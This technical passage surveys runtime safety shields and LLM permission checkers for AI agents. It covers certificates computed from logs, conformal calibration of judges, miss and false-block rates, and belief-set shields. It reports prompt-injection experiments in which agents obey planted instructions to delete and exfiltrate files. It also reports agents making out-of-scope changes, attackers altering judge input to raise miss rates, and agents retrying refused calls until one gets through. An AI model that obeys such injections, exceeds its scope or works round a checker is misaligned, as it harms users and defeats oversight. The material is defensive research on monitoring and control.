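Software can still estimate a probability from logs, but the estimate is an average over different histories. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the probabilities of an abstract model as weighted averages of the original ones, with many possible choices of weights. In logs, the weights reflect how often the recorded agent produced each history. If a careful agent pays from the wrong session once in 1,000 payments, the estimated risk of the pay action in abstract state q1 is 0.1%. An agent that follows an instruction planted in an email might choose the wrong session every time, and its risk in q1 would be 100%.

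The assumption is about predicting the next state, but deciding what to permit can require further memory. In an example from Heck and colleagues, what amounts to a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe action and an action that certainly causes harm. The permitted risk is 50%. An agent that takes the harmful action in only one of the rooms, whichever it is, stays within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both causes harm every time. A shield has information only about the room the agent has reached, so it cannot allow both kinds of acceptable agent without also allowing the unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can always guarantee probabilistic safety while leaving every safe agent unrestricted. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore tracks a "violation budget", the amount of risk still available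 for the rest of the run, alongside the automaton state.

### A certificate computed from logs

Baheri and Wei apply these ideas to language-model agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, the paper that describes the shield with the HALT action. They want an upper limit on the probability that a run reaches an unsafe state within a horizon of H steps. The limit should hold for any agent behind the shield and use data from ordinary logs.

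The designer chooses a few predicates, such as "holds write capability", "inside a protected directory" and "an irreversible call has executed", and the map φ turns a transcript into their truth values. The actions are types of tool call, so any argument that affects safety, such as a file path, has to appear in the action type or in the state. Besides the Markov assumption, Baheri and Wei assume that unsafe states are permanent, that the HALT action always ends the run safely, and that a tool responds the same way whichever agent calls it.

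The next step is to estimate the transition probabilities. For each pair of state and action, the method takes the first n recorded results, where the designer has fixed n before looking at the logs. This precaution is needed because the number of visits to a pair can depend on what happened on earlier visits. The observed frequencies are only estimates, so the method surrounds them with a confidence set, which contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

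β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) · R / c ) )

Here k ≥ 2 is the number of possible next states, R is the number of pairs with more than one possible next state, and c is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets doesn't contain the true probabilities. With k = 2, R = 100, c = 5% and n = 10,000, β is about 0.04, so each of the two probabilities may be off by about 0.02. If 1% of the logged calls ended in harm, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

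If a pair has too few records, its confidence set contains every distribution over the listed next states. An action that never appears in the logs therefore counts as possibly harmful whenever its list includes a harmful state. The designer must supply these lists, and the guarantee fails if any list omits a next state that can occur.

The method then computes the worst case backwards from the end of the run. Let V_k(s) be the limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k more steps from s. It is always 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT, and V₀ is 0 in every other state. For those other states,

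V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over distributions p in the confidence set, of Σ p(s′) · V_{k−1}(s′)

The first maximum picks the most dangerous action the shield permits, and the second picks the most dangerous probabilities consistent with the logs. If an action has a worst-case risk of 3% and otherwise returns the agent to the same state, the recursion becomes V_k = 0.03 + 0.97 V_{k−1}, which gives a risk of 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, after ten steps. The raw estimate of 1% would have given about 10%.

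If the designer tolerates only a 5% risk, the shield must forbid this action in this state. Baheri and Wei's algorithm starts by permitting every action, then removes one at a time until V_H at the starting state is within the limit. It prefers to remove actions that a competent agent rarely needs. It always succeeds, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk.

The result is a certificate that, with probability at least 1 − c over the draw of the logs, every agent that executes only permitted actions has at most the computed risk. This holds even if the agent remembers the whole transcript, acts randomly or tries to cause harm. The recursion already uses the worst permitted choice at each step, and under the Markov assumption, remembering the transcript does not change what a call will do. A company can therefore replace the language model without recomputing anything, provided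 that the tools, permissions, predicates and definition of harm stay the same.

### What remaining history dependence costs

The Markov assumption will rarely hold exactly, so Baheri and Wei also calculate the price of a small departure from it. Take any two histories with the same abstract state, and compare the distributions of the next state after the same action. Suppose that the absolute differences between the two never add up to more than η. Then the true risk is at most

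V_H(s₀) + Hη/2

where s₀ is the starting state. A total difference of η can move at most η/2 of probability from harmless results to harmful ones, and this can happen at each of the H steps.

With H = 10 steps and η = 0.01, the surcharge is 0.05, which uses up the whole 5% limit that Baheri and Wei set in their main experiment, even though no result's probability differs by more than half a percentage point between histories. Over 100 steps, the surcharge would be 0.5.

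The formula does not help with the two sessions, because a payment that is certainly authorised after one history and certainly unauthorised after the other gives η its largest possible value, 2. The surcharge is then H, and an upper limit of 10 is useless for a probability, which never exceeds 1. A designer can use the surcharge to allow for slight variations in how often a tool misfires, but has to add to the state any missing fact that decides whether an action is harmful.

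### Seven controllers in a sandbox

Baheri and Wei tested the method in a simulated file system. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in the protected directory, whether it had write access, whether it had received confirmation and whether it had issued a destructive call. The agent's task was to make an authorised change in the production directory. It could cause harm by gaining write access there before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message.

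The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either of these things. A baseline that treated the logged frequencies as exact assigned the unseen dangers zero probability and certified zero risk. An adversarial agent then caused harm on every random seed. The robust shield stopped the adversary while forbidding only 4.2% of the state–action pairs. A simpler rule that forbade every pair seen fewer than ten times was equally safe but forbade 80.2%.

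The researchers then put seven controllers behind one shield: the scripted agent, and three Qwen2.5 language models (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) each run at two randomness settings. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In about 30% of them, the first file the agent read contained a planted instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. Without the shield, the controllers' unsafe rates ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. At 95% confidence, each controller's true unsafe rate with the shield is below 2%, and the average across controllers is below 0.29%.

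The shield's effect on useful work varied by model. At the less random setting, the largest model had caused harm by obeying the planted instruction in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked only the 39 deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. The middle model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a refusal it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model kept starting with a forbidden call and never finished the task.

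These models are small and date from 2024, but the certificate does not depend on their ability. It depends much more on φ, and in the sandbox the software can determine exactly which directory the agent is in and whether confirmation has arrived. The analysis takes such predicate values as correct and has no separate variable for the true values, so a labelling function that labelled a planted "approved" as a real confirmation would make the shield use the wrong row of its table.

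### Why a test can refute predicates but not certify them

Baheri and Wei checked their logs for violations of the Markov assumption. For each state–action pair with enough data, they tested whether the next state depended on the previous state. If the assumption holds, the previous state should make no difference beyond chance. None of the 15 testable pairs in the sandbox failed. After they deleted the "confirmation" predicate, which merged states with and without confirmation, 4 of the 7 testable pairs failed.

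Such a failure is good evidence that the predicates leave out something that affects what happens next. A pass is much weaker evidence that they leave nothing out, because the test covers only pairs that occur often in the logs, and a careful agent's logs contain few dangerous pairs. The test also detects dependence only on the history it examines, which here is the previous state. Including more history leaves less data for each comparison. In a second environment, a grid of 49 cells, adding the previous action to the comparison reduced the number of testable pairs from 160 to none.

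Testing could easily miss the two-session problem. If the logs come from a month in which the agent served one customer at a time, "verified" always referred to the right person, and no statistical test of those logs can reveal the ambiguity, which first appears when two sessions overlap.

The test also cannot supply a trustworthy η for the surcharge. In the intact sandbox, the largest measured difference was 0.08, well below the 0.20 that randomly shuffling the data could produce. Using 0.08 as η would still add 0.4 to the risk limit over ten steps. Keeping the surcharge within the 5% limit would require an η of at most 0.01, far below the noise.

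An abstraction can also be perfectly predictable and still omit what matters for safety. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that merging all states into one still gives a Markov representation. The next abstract state is perfectly predictable because there is only one. If "paid from an unverified session" is not among the predicates, the abstract state does not record such a payment. The labels may then pass every test while the certificate limits the risk of some other harm.

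A designer who adds a predicate after a failed test should compute the certificate from new logs, because the proof assumes that the predicates were chosen without using the certificate's data.

### Probabilities learned from an agent's own runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses a Markov chain to warn of a possible rule violation before it is close. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard converts recorded runs into abstract states and counts the transitions between them. From "stove off, robot in kitchen", 31 of 184 transitions led to "stove on", so the chain gives this step a probability of 16.85%. During a run, the monitor computes the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes when it falls below a threshold. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the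 prompt, which the agent may ignore.

Baheri and Wei estimate the effects of a tool call and assume the worst-case choice of call. ProbGuard's 16.85% instead depends on both how the stove behaves and how often this particular robot decides to cook. The framework accepts any kind of agent, and its developers also tested it on driving software that uses no language model. But the learned probabilities are specific to the agent, prompt and mix of tasks that produced the runs. If a new model cooks more often or forgets the stove more often, ProbGuard has to learn a new chain for it.

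In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, 40.63% of runs were unsafe without the monitor. At a threshold of 0.9, stopping the agent cut this to 2.60%, but task completion fell from 59.38% to 10.42%. Adding a warning instead left 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% complete. In the driving tests, one threshold let the monitor warn of a violation up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the threshold without false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

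Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs. By their analysis, guaranteeing an error below 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks and between 185 and 1,016 for driving. The driving figure depends on a weaker method that assigns zero probability to any transition missing from the data. The same assumption led the baseline in the file-system sandbox to certify a dangerous shield. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say that their bounds cover errors from limited data but not from an inadequate abstraction, so more runs would not fix a missing predicate.

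*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns the abstraction itself. It sorts each step of a run into one of 16 or 32 event types, which have no meaning fixed in advance. A small neural network reads the sequence of events and estimates the risk that the task will soon fail. PrefixGuard also builds a finite automaton from the same events, merging histories with similar risks into one state. The automaton's transitions are deterministic, and each state has a failure probability estimated from a separate set of runs.

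One state of this automaton shows how much an average can hide. On a customer-service benchmark, its estimated risk of failure within three steps was 13.8%. Huang and colleagues then added a rule that the agent must read something between any two changes it makes, and tracked it with a second automaton. This divided the same state into three groups:

| Status under the added rule | Visits | Risk of failure |
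|---|---|---|
| Ready for another change | 283 | 9.8% |
| A read is due first | 53 | 15.8% |
| Rule already broken | 69 | 30.8% |

The original 13.8% is close to the average of these risks weighted by visits. It would be far too low for an agent that usually makes changes without reading in between, even if each group's risk stayed the same. Huang and colleagues drew their data from 17 agent programs and 39 language models. But every task in the test data also appeared in training, and they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

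PrefixGuard's risks also depend on what the benchmark counts as failure. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five rules, such as whether an order's status permitted the requested change, and found that 21 had broken at least one. A monitor trained only on final outcomes would treat those runs as examples of safe behaviour.

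## From labelling errors to the probability of a violation

When a rule needs a label that only a language model can supply, a designer can't prove that the agent will never break the rule. The designer can still estimate, and sometimes bound, the probability that a run of H steps contains at least one missed violation. Lowering that probability usually means blocking more permitted actions.

### Misses, false blocks and the curve between them

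A judge usually returns a score, and the shield blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold θ. Two rates describe the result:

- The miss rate β is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the shield allows.
- The false-block rate α is the share of permitted proposals that the shield blocks.

Lowering θ makes the shield stricter, which reduces β and raises α. Plotting the two rates for every θ gives a version of the judge's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from blocking everything to allowing everything. Blocking at random would give the straight line β = 1 − α between these ends, so a judge is useful only if its curve lies below that line.

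Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two such points for the permission checker in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage, instructed to err towards blocking, had a false-block rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. In the full system, a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first stage flagged, which changes the rates to 0.4% and 17%. The false-block rates come from 10,000 real tool calls, but the miss rates come from only 52 real dangerous actions, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can label it. With so few examples, the 17% is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

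Most blocked calls can be harmless even when the false-block rate is low. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 calls contain 10 dangerous ones. At the full system's rates, the checker would block about 8 of those and about 40 harmless calls.

A miss rate also depends on which violations are in the test. Anthropic published further results in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the same product independently. The versions differ, but so do the violations:

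| Violations in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 24 actions outside the permitted scope, under vague instructions | 54% |

In the study with paid testers, people who reviewed the same commands missed 86% of them, so a fallible judge can still be better than human review. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

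Ray's Theorem 2 describes the best achievable trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, assuming that the information the judge receives before the action is fixed and that the shield's decisions do not affect it. For each miss rate, a rule achieves the lowest possible false-block rate by blocking whenever the information is sufficiently more probable under a violation than under a permitted action, and choosing at random in borderline cases. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. No combination of judges that uses only the same information can do better. Extra information can improve the best possible rule and never makes it worse, but a particular model may still use it badly.

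The 54% in the table shows how much missing information can matter. Yang and colleagues tested the checkers of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 operations tasks that deliberately left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without mentioning that the agent could delete only the user's own files. Codex's checker blocked 7% of the out-of-scope actions and 10% of the authorised ones, which is no better than blocking at random. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor any tool output.

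The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false-block rates fell to 2% or 3%. In a separate comparison of ten model settings, adding tool outputs and details of the affected objects left the average miss rate at about 60% when the limits were unstated, but reduced it from 9% to 1% when they were stated. Stronger models did not consistently help.

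### From one step to a whole run

Suppose that each proposal breaks the rule with probability q, that the shield misses each violation with probability β, and that neither event depends on earlier steps. A step then produces a missed violation with probability qβ. All H steps avoid one with probability (1 − qβ)^H, so

P(at least one missed violation in H steps) = 1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With q = 0.1, β = 0.05 and H = 50, the probability that at least one violation gets through in a run is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%, even though the judge catches 95% of violations. If an attacker controls the agent and every proposal is a violation, q is 1 and the probability rises to 92%.

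Ray checks the theory on a synthetic judge whose scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for permitted actions and one for violations. Their centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart, so a random violation scores higher than a random permitted action 96% of the time. For this judge, the formula gives the following risks over 50 steps with q = 0.1:

| Miss rate | False-block rate | Chance of a missed violation in 50 steps |
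|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | 10.6% | 41% |
| 5% | 20% | 22% |
| 1% | 43% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 72% | 0.5% |

Keeping the risk below 5% means blocking more than two-fifths of the permitted actions, even with a judge this good.

Because the risk depends on the product qβ, halving the number of violations the agent proposes helps as much as halving the miss rate, and it causes no false blocks. In Yang and colleagues' original runs, 13 of the 128 tasks ended with out-of-scope changes for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. They also reran all 128 tasks with each agent after giving it the stated limits, and none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope proposal.

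#### Errors that come together

The formula's independence assumption is often false. A false v in the payments automaton can leave the shield in the wrong state for dozens of steps, and a judge that mislabels one kind of request may do so every time.

Take an extreme case with the same average miss rate of 5%. In 5% of runs the judge misses every violation, and in all other runs it misses none. The chance of at least one missed violation is then

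0.05 × (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) ≈ 5%

instead of 22%. Clustering makes bad runs rarer, but each of them now contains about five missed violations on average. If the judge's blind spot is a certain kind of task, a customer who only has tasks of that kind faces a risk of more than 99%.

If the misses instead never fall in the same run, the risk is Hqβ, or 25%. It cannot be higher, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound). This holds however the errors are related, so a cautious designer would use 25% rather than 22%.

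Correlated errors do more harm when a designer relies on several judges to catch each other's mistakes. Suppose the shield blocks an action if either of two judges flags it, and each judge misses 5% of violations. The shield would miss 0.25% of violations if the judges' errors were independent, but 5% if their errors were identical. If each judge has a false-block rate of 10%, the shield's rate lies between 10% and 20%.

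The evidence suggests that models used as judges often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, and only small gains from combining them. Agreement between judges can also mislead anyone estimating their accuracy without correct labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that such estimates typically assume independent errors and fail when the models share a mistake.

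### Conformal calibration

The calculations above assume a known miss rate. Conformal calibration instead uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits the average miss rate, without assuming any shape for the score distribution.

The designer collects n proposals that people have labelled as violations and has the judge score them. For a target miss rate τ, let k be (n + 1)τ rounded down to a whole number. The threshold θ is the k-th lowest score. If k is zero, no such score exists, so the shield has to block everything.

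The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the n examples and the next violation in deployment are equally likely to have come in any order. If there are no ties, the next violation's score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The shield misses the violation only if the violation's score is among the k lowest, which has probability k/(n + 1), at most τ. With 99 examples and a 5% target, θ is the fifth-lowest score.

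This is a special case of the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which works for any bounded loss that never increases as the shield becomes stricter. The miss rate has this property. The paper shows that without it, the expected loss can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount. *ReCIRC* (2026) notes that the method also keeps the expected loss fairly close to the target. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least τ − 2/(n + 1), or 3% in the example with 99 violations.

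The guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A company that calibrates once uses one threshold, which may be worse than average. In the example, if the violations are independent draws, about one calibration set in 20 gives a threshold with a true miss rate above 9%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) develops a method that controls the risk with high probability instead of on average.

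#### The data that a long run needs

Ray's Theorem 4 extends the guarantee from one step to a run of H steps. If the designer accepts a risk δ over the run, the target for each step is δ/H. By the union bound, the chance of at least one missed violation is at most H × δ/H = δ. The errors at different steps need not be independent, but the violations at each step must be exchangeable with the calibration examples.

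For k to be at least 1, n must be at least 1/τ − 1. This sets a minimum on the number of labelled violations:

| Accepted risk δ | Steps H | Target per step | Labelled violations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.001 | 999 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.0002 | 4,999 |
| 1% | 500 | 0.00002 | 49,999 |

These minimums apply even to a judge that misses none of the examples. With 4,999 violations, θ has to be the lowest of their scores, so a single violation that looks harmless can make θ low enough to block nearly everything. Anthropic's 52 real dangerous actions could support a target of 1/53 per step at best, which allows a risk of up to 94% over 50 steps.

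The theorem also does not use q, so it covers the case where every proposal is a violation. If the designer knew that q was 0.1 and that errors were independent, a miss rate of about 1% would keep the 50-step risk at 5%, whereas the theorem requires 0.1%.

Harmless examples are much easier to find than violations, and they can be used for calibration if the loss is defined differently. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates a separate threshold for each type of field in a tool call and counts allowed violations as a share of all fields of that type, so the sample can include harmless fields. But the resulting limit applies to qβ instead of β, so it holds only while violations are about as common as they were in the sample, and an attacker can easily change how common they are.

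Ray also shows how to avoid the factor H by calibrating on episodes, meaning complete runs. Each episode gets the lowest score of any violation in it, or infinity if it contains none. The shield misses at least one violation exactly when this score is below θ. Applying the same procedure to these scores with target δ limits the risk for the whole run to δ. A 1% limit then needs at least 99 labelled episodes instead of 4,999 labelled violations. But people have to find every violation in those episodes, and whole episodes must be exchangeable with future ones. The recorded proposals must also be the ones the agent would have made with the shield running, which is a doubtful assumption for any agent that reacts to a refusal.

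### Twenty-three judges and a running agent

Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo: 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals of planted attacks. The judges' area under the ROC curve (AUC) ranged from 0.660 to 0.858. AUC is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted item, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Judges with more parameters did not reliably have a higher AUC.

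At a target of δ = 0.05 for a single step, calibration forced every judge to block everything, entirely because the sample was so small. Ray calibrated on half of the data at a time, which left 17 or 18 violations, and (18 + 1) × 0.05 = 0.95 rounds down to zero. Even a perfect judge would have had to block everything, whereas 19 violations would have been enough to avoid this. Ray acknowledges the effect and treats it as a reason to collect more violations.

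The results at δ = 0.10 are more informative because the procedure can then use the lowest score. Gemma 2 9B, with an AUC of 0.813, missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests. On an easier set of 60 tool calls, Qwen 2.5 7B missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls. The 3-billion-parameter version blocked 58% of the permitted calls in that set, and the 0.5-billion version blocked all of them.

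Most of the judges Ray names are open models from 2024 with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. The panel also included larger commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025. Newer judges may score higher, but in this test they too would receive only the text of each instruction, without its source.

Ray then put judges in control of a running agent, Qwen 2.5 7B, and exposed it to planted instructions in 949 episodes per condition:

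| Judge | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 0.254 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, θ = 0.7 | 12% | 30 of 949 | 0.243 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, θ = 0.5 | 78% | 4 of 949 | 0.180 |

The stricter shield cut successful attacks by 91%, but much of this came from blocking 78% of calls. If each attack needed one call and the agent never retried, blocking that share at random would have reduced 45 attacks to about 10. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a shield, yet the 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 85% of calls and task success fell from 0.264 to 0.163. The lighter shield's reduction in attacks was not statistically significant overall.

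The earlier scores did not predict these results well. On instructions from the Slack tasks, the 3-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing, and Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.84. With the agent running, the smaller judge reduced successful Slack attacks from 25 to 3 out of 105, while Gemma made no significant improvement at any of three thresholds. This is partly because the smaller judge blocked 60% of calls and Gemma blocked at most 3%. The Slack scores are also based on only five attack goals.

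The agent in these runs is small and old, and it failed most of its tasks even without a shield. Current agents are much harder to mislead. In a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the permission checker on, and the average success rate was 0.09% with it off. But the attackers had prepared their attacks against an older Claude model, so the test does not measure how well attacks adapted to the newer models would work.

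### How blocking changes what comes next

A refusal becomes part of the history that the agent reads, so it can change every later proposal. Ray illustrates this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically when nothing is blocked and receive the same scores from the judge. After a refusal, the first continues harmlessly, while the second may propose a new violation, so the second needs more blocking to be equally safe. Logs recorded without the shield contain no refusals, so nobody can use them to distinguish the two systems, however many they collect.

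*LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that when refusals came with no explanation, Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 attempts per action. This fell to 1.4 when the refusal explained what was missing. Across all the models tested, explanations raised the share of refused actions that the agent later completed properly from 5.5% to 9.1%.

If an agent rewords a refused call and tries again, a fallible judge may let it through, whereas an automaton with correct labels returns the same result every time in the same state. Anthropic's checker lets the agent continue after a refusal but stops it after three in a row or 20 in total. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying the same violation would succeed within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. Attempts at the same action are probably correlated, so the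 real figure is likely to be lower.

The harm from a false block also depends on what the agent does next. *TACT-Bench* (2026) examined a guard that checks calls against a written policy, in 1,242 episodes without an attack. The guard held back 175 authorised calls until the agent had completed a step such as asking for confirmation, and then let them pass. It never approved another 147, which were spread across 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed. In a much smaller sample, *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) found that agents still achieved what the user had authorised after 12 of 13 blocks on unauthorised proposals, but after none of the 9 blocks on authorised ones.

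Blocking might even cause attacks. In Ray's paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter shield, and 5 succeeded only with it. Ray takes those five as proof that a refusal can steer the agent into a different attack, but ordinary variation between runs could account for them. Without a shield, the same episodes produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the rerun, so at least seven outcomes changed with no shield involved.

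#### Planning for the agent's reaction

If a designer knows how the agent reacts, the shield can account for this. Ray's Theorem 3 shows how to compute the best trade-off for any finite model that specifies these reactions, and proves that an optimal shield never needs to mix more than two fixed strategies.

In Ray's worked example, the agent makes one proposal and, if the shield blocks it, a second. The first proposal scores high with probability 0.4 and low otherwise. It is a violation with probability 0.8 if it scores high and 0.2 if it scores low. The second proposal always gets the same score. It is a violation with probability 0.6 if the blocked proposal scored high and 0.02 if it scored low. The designer accepts a 5% chance of a missed violation.

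One strategy blocks every first proposal, then allows the second only if the first scored low. It blocks an average of 0.72 permitted proposals per episode and has a risk of 1.2%. Another strategy allows a low-scoring first proposal, but blocks a high-scoring one and whatever follows it. It blocks an average of 0.24 permitted proposals per episode and has a risk of 12%. Randomly using the first strategy in about 65% of episodes and the second in the rest gives a risk of 5% and an average of 0.55 false blocks per episode. A shield that ignores the earlier score and uses only the current score and step number has to make an average of 0.86 false blocks per episode to reach the same risk.

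Nobody has such exact numbers for a real agent, so someone has to observe how it reacts. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this without repeating every run, by replaying logged episodes up to the first call that the new shield would block. If the shield never blocks anything, the log already gives the outcome. If the shield ends the episode at the first block, the log is also enough, provided that it records whether any harm came before that point. Without that timing, the certified upper limit on harm was up to 2.5 times as high.

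If the shield lets the agent try again after a block, the log doesn't show what the agent would do next. Zhao and colleagues restored the saved state at the blocked call and ran the agent from there. In their sandbox, 7,200 logged episodes were not enough to decide whether to approve either of two such shields. Rerunning only the blocked episodes led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many agent calls. The method assumes that the agent doesn't know about the shield in advance, because an agent that does may behave differently before the first block.

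Feedback also undermines calibration, because proposals made after a refusal may not be exchangeable with those in the calibration sample. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which a developer uses data from a safe agent to decide how far a new agent may depart from it. The method weights each recorded action by the ratio of the new agent's probability of taking it to the safe agent's, and limits that ratio. This works only when the developer can compute both probabilities and the environment stays the same.

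### Deliberate mislabelling

Calibration on ordinary violations assumes that nobody is trying to make the next one look harmless. In Ray's model of an attack, the proposed action stays the same, but the attacker can alter the text that the judge reads, up to a fixed budget such as a maximum number of inserted words. Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that any such alteration can cause at any threshold. The miss rate at each step is then at most δ/H + η, and adding up the H steps gives Ray's Theorem 5:

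P(at least one missed violation) ≤ δ + Hη

With δ = 5%, H = 50 and η = 1%, the limit rises from 5% to 55%. With η = 2%, it exceeds 100% and therefore provides no guarantee.

Recalibration restores the original limit if the designer has established that η is smaller than δ/H. The designer then calibrates to the stricter target δ/H − η, so the attack can raise the miss rate to at most δ/H. For δ = 5% and H = 50, η has to be below 0.1%. If η is 0.05%, the new target is 0.05% and the minimum number of labelled violations rises from 999 to 1,999. The stricter threshold also causes more false blocks.

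In Ray's experiment, one short addition to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges at a fixed threshold. That is hundreds of times more than recalibration could offset in the example. An experiment of this kind can establish only a lower limit on η, because an untried alteration may work better. Ray lists how to establish an upper limit from data as an open problem. If an attacker can make violations score exactly like permitted actions, a shield that relies on the score must block everything to avoid missing any violations.

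Labels taken from system records avoid this problem, because the attacker can alter only the text the judge reads. Where a rule needs a judge, the designer can restrict that text. Anthropic removes tool outputs and the agent's messages from its judge's input, leaving the user's messages and the tool calls. An instruction planted in a web page therefore never reaches the judge, and the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action.

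The restriction can also hide facts that the judge needs. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, judges given the limits of permission missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when tool outputs were withheld and 4% when they were included. Software could look up the owner and pass only the owner's name to the judge, which would leave an attacker less text to manipulate.

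## Shields that allow for every possible state

A shield that tracks a single state is reliable only if that state is correct. When a label is ambiguous, the shield can instead track every state consistent with the observations and allow an action only if it is safe from all of them. This makes it possible to prove that the true trace is safe without requiring perfect labels or accepting a small probability of a violation. The proof needs an error model that specifies which labelling errors can occur.

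### The belief set and its update

A belief set B is the set of all states that are possible given everything observed so far. For each report z, the error model lists the set E(z) of true labels that could lie behind it. If a reported x is always correct, for example, E(x) contains only x. After a report z, the shield applies the transition function to every combination of a possible state and a possible label:

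B′ = {δ(q, ℓ) : q ∈ B, ℓ ∈ E(z)}

The shield allows a proposed action a only if δ(q, a) ≠ bad for every state q in B. If it allows the action, it updates each state in B with a.

Suppose the payments agent requests a verification and the identity service replies "Your request has been processed." The user may have passed, or the service may only have finished handling the request. E(processed) therefore contains v and "no label", and the run could continue like this:

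{q0} →(processed) {q0, q1} →(v) {q1} →(pay) {q1}

While the belief set is {q0, q1}, the shield blocks pay, because pay leads from q0 to bad. The agent can't pay until a clear v arrives. A report about the current state can also shrink the set. If the service confirms that the user is not verified, the shield removes q1, leaving {q0}.

A simpler shield that treated every ambiguous reply as a failed verification would make the same decisions here, because v can only help satisfy the rule. Belief sets are more useful when neither kind of error is safe, as with the button that locks payments on one press and unlocks them on the next. Suppose payments are unlocked and an unclear report may mean that someone pressed the button. The shield's state may be wrong whether it ignores the report or counts it as a press. The belief set {locked, unlocked} avoids both errors, but it keeps both states until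 a report states whether payments are locked.

### Why the true trace is safe

If the true label at every step belongs to E(z), where z is the report at that step, then the true state is always in B. At the start, B contains only the true state, q0. If the true state q is in B and the next true label is ℓ, the update adds the new true state, δ(q, ℓ), to B′. An allowed action likewise updates every member of B, including the true state.

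The shield allows an action only if the action is safe from every state in B, so any allowed action is safe from the true state. If outside events cannot lead to bad, as in the payments automaton, the true state never enters bad and the true trace obeys the rule.

For the payments rule, the shield also blocks no more than this guarantee requires. Every state in B is the end of some sequence of true labels that fits both the reports and the error model, so if the shield refuses a payment, that payment would break the rule in at least one possible history. Any other shield with the same reports and guarantee would have to refuse it too.

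When outside events can cause a violation, the shield needs a single action that is safe in every possible state, not just a safe action for each state. Suppose a drone with an almost empty battery has to land on one of two pads, one of which is occupied. Landing on the free pad is safe, but if the drone's belief set includes both cases, no single action is safe in both. The shield has to keep the drone out of that situation, for example by making it look at the pads while it still has power to wait. The search for the winning region therefore has to run over belief sets instead of single states. A belief set is winning if some action leads only to winning belief sets, whatever happens and whatever the shield observes next.

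### How the error model determines what gets blocked

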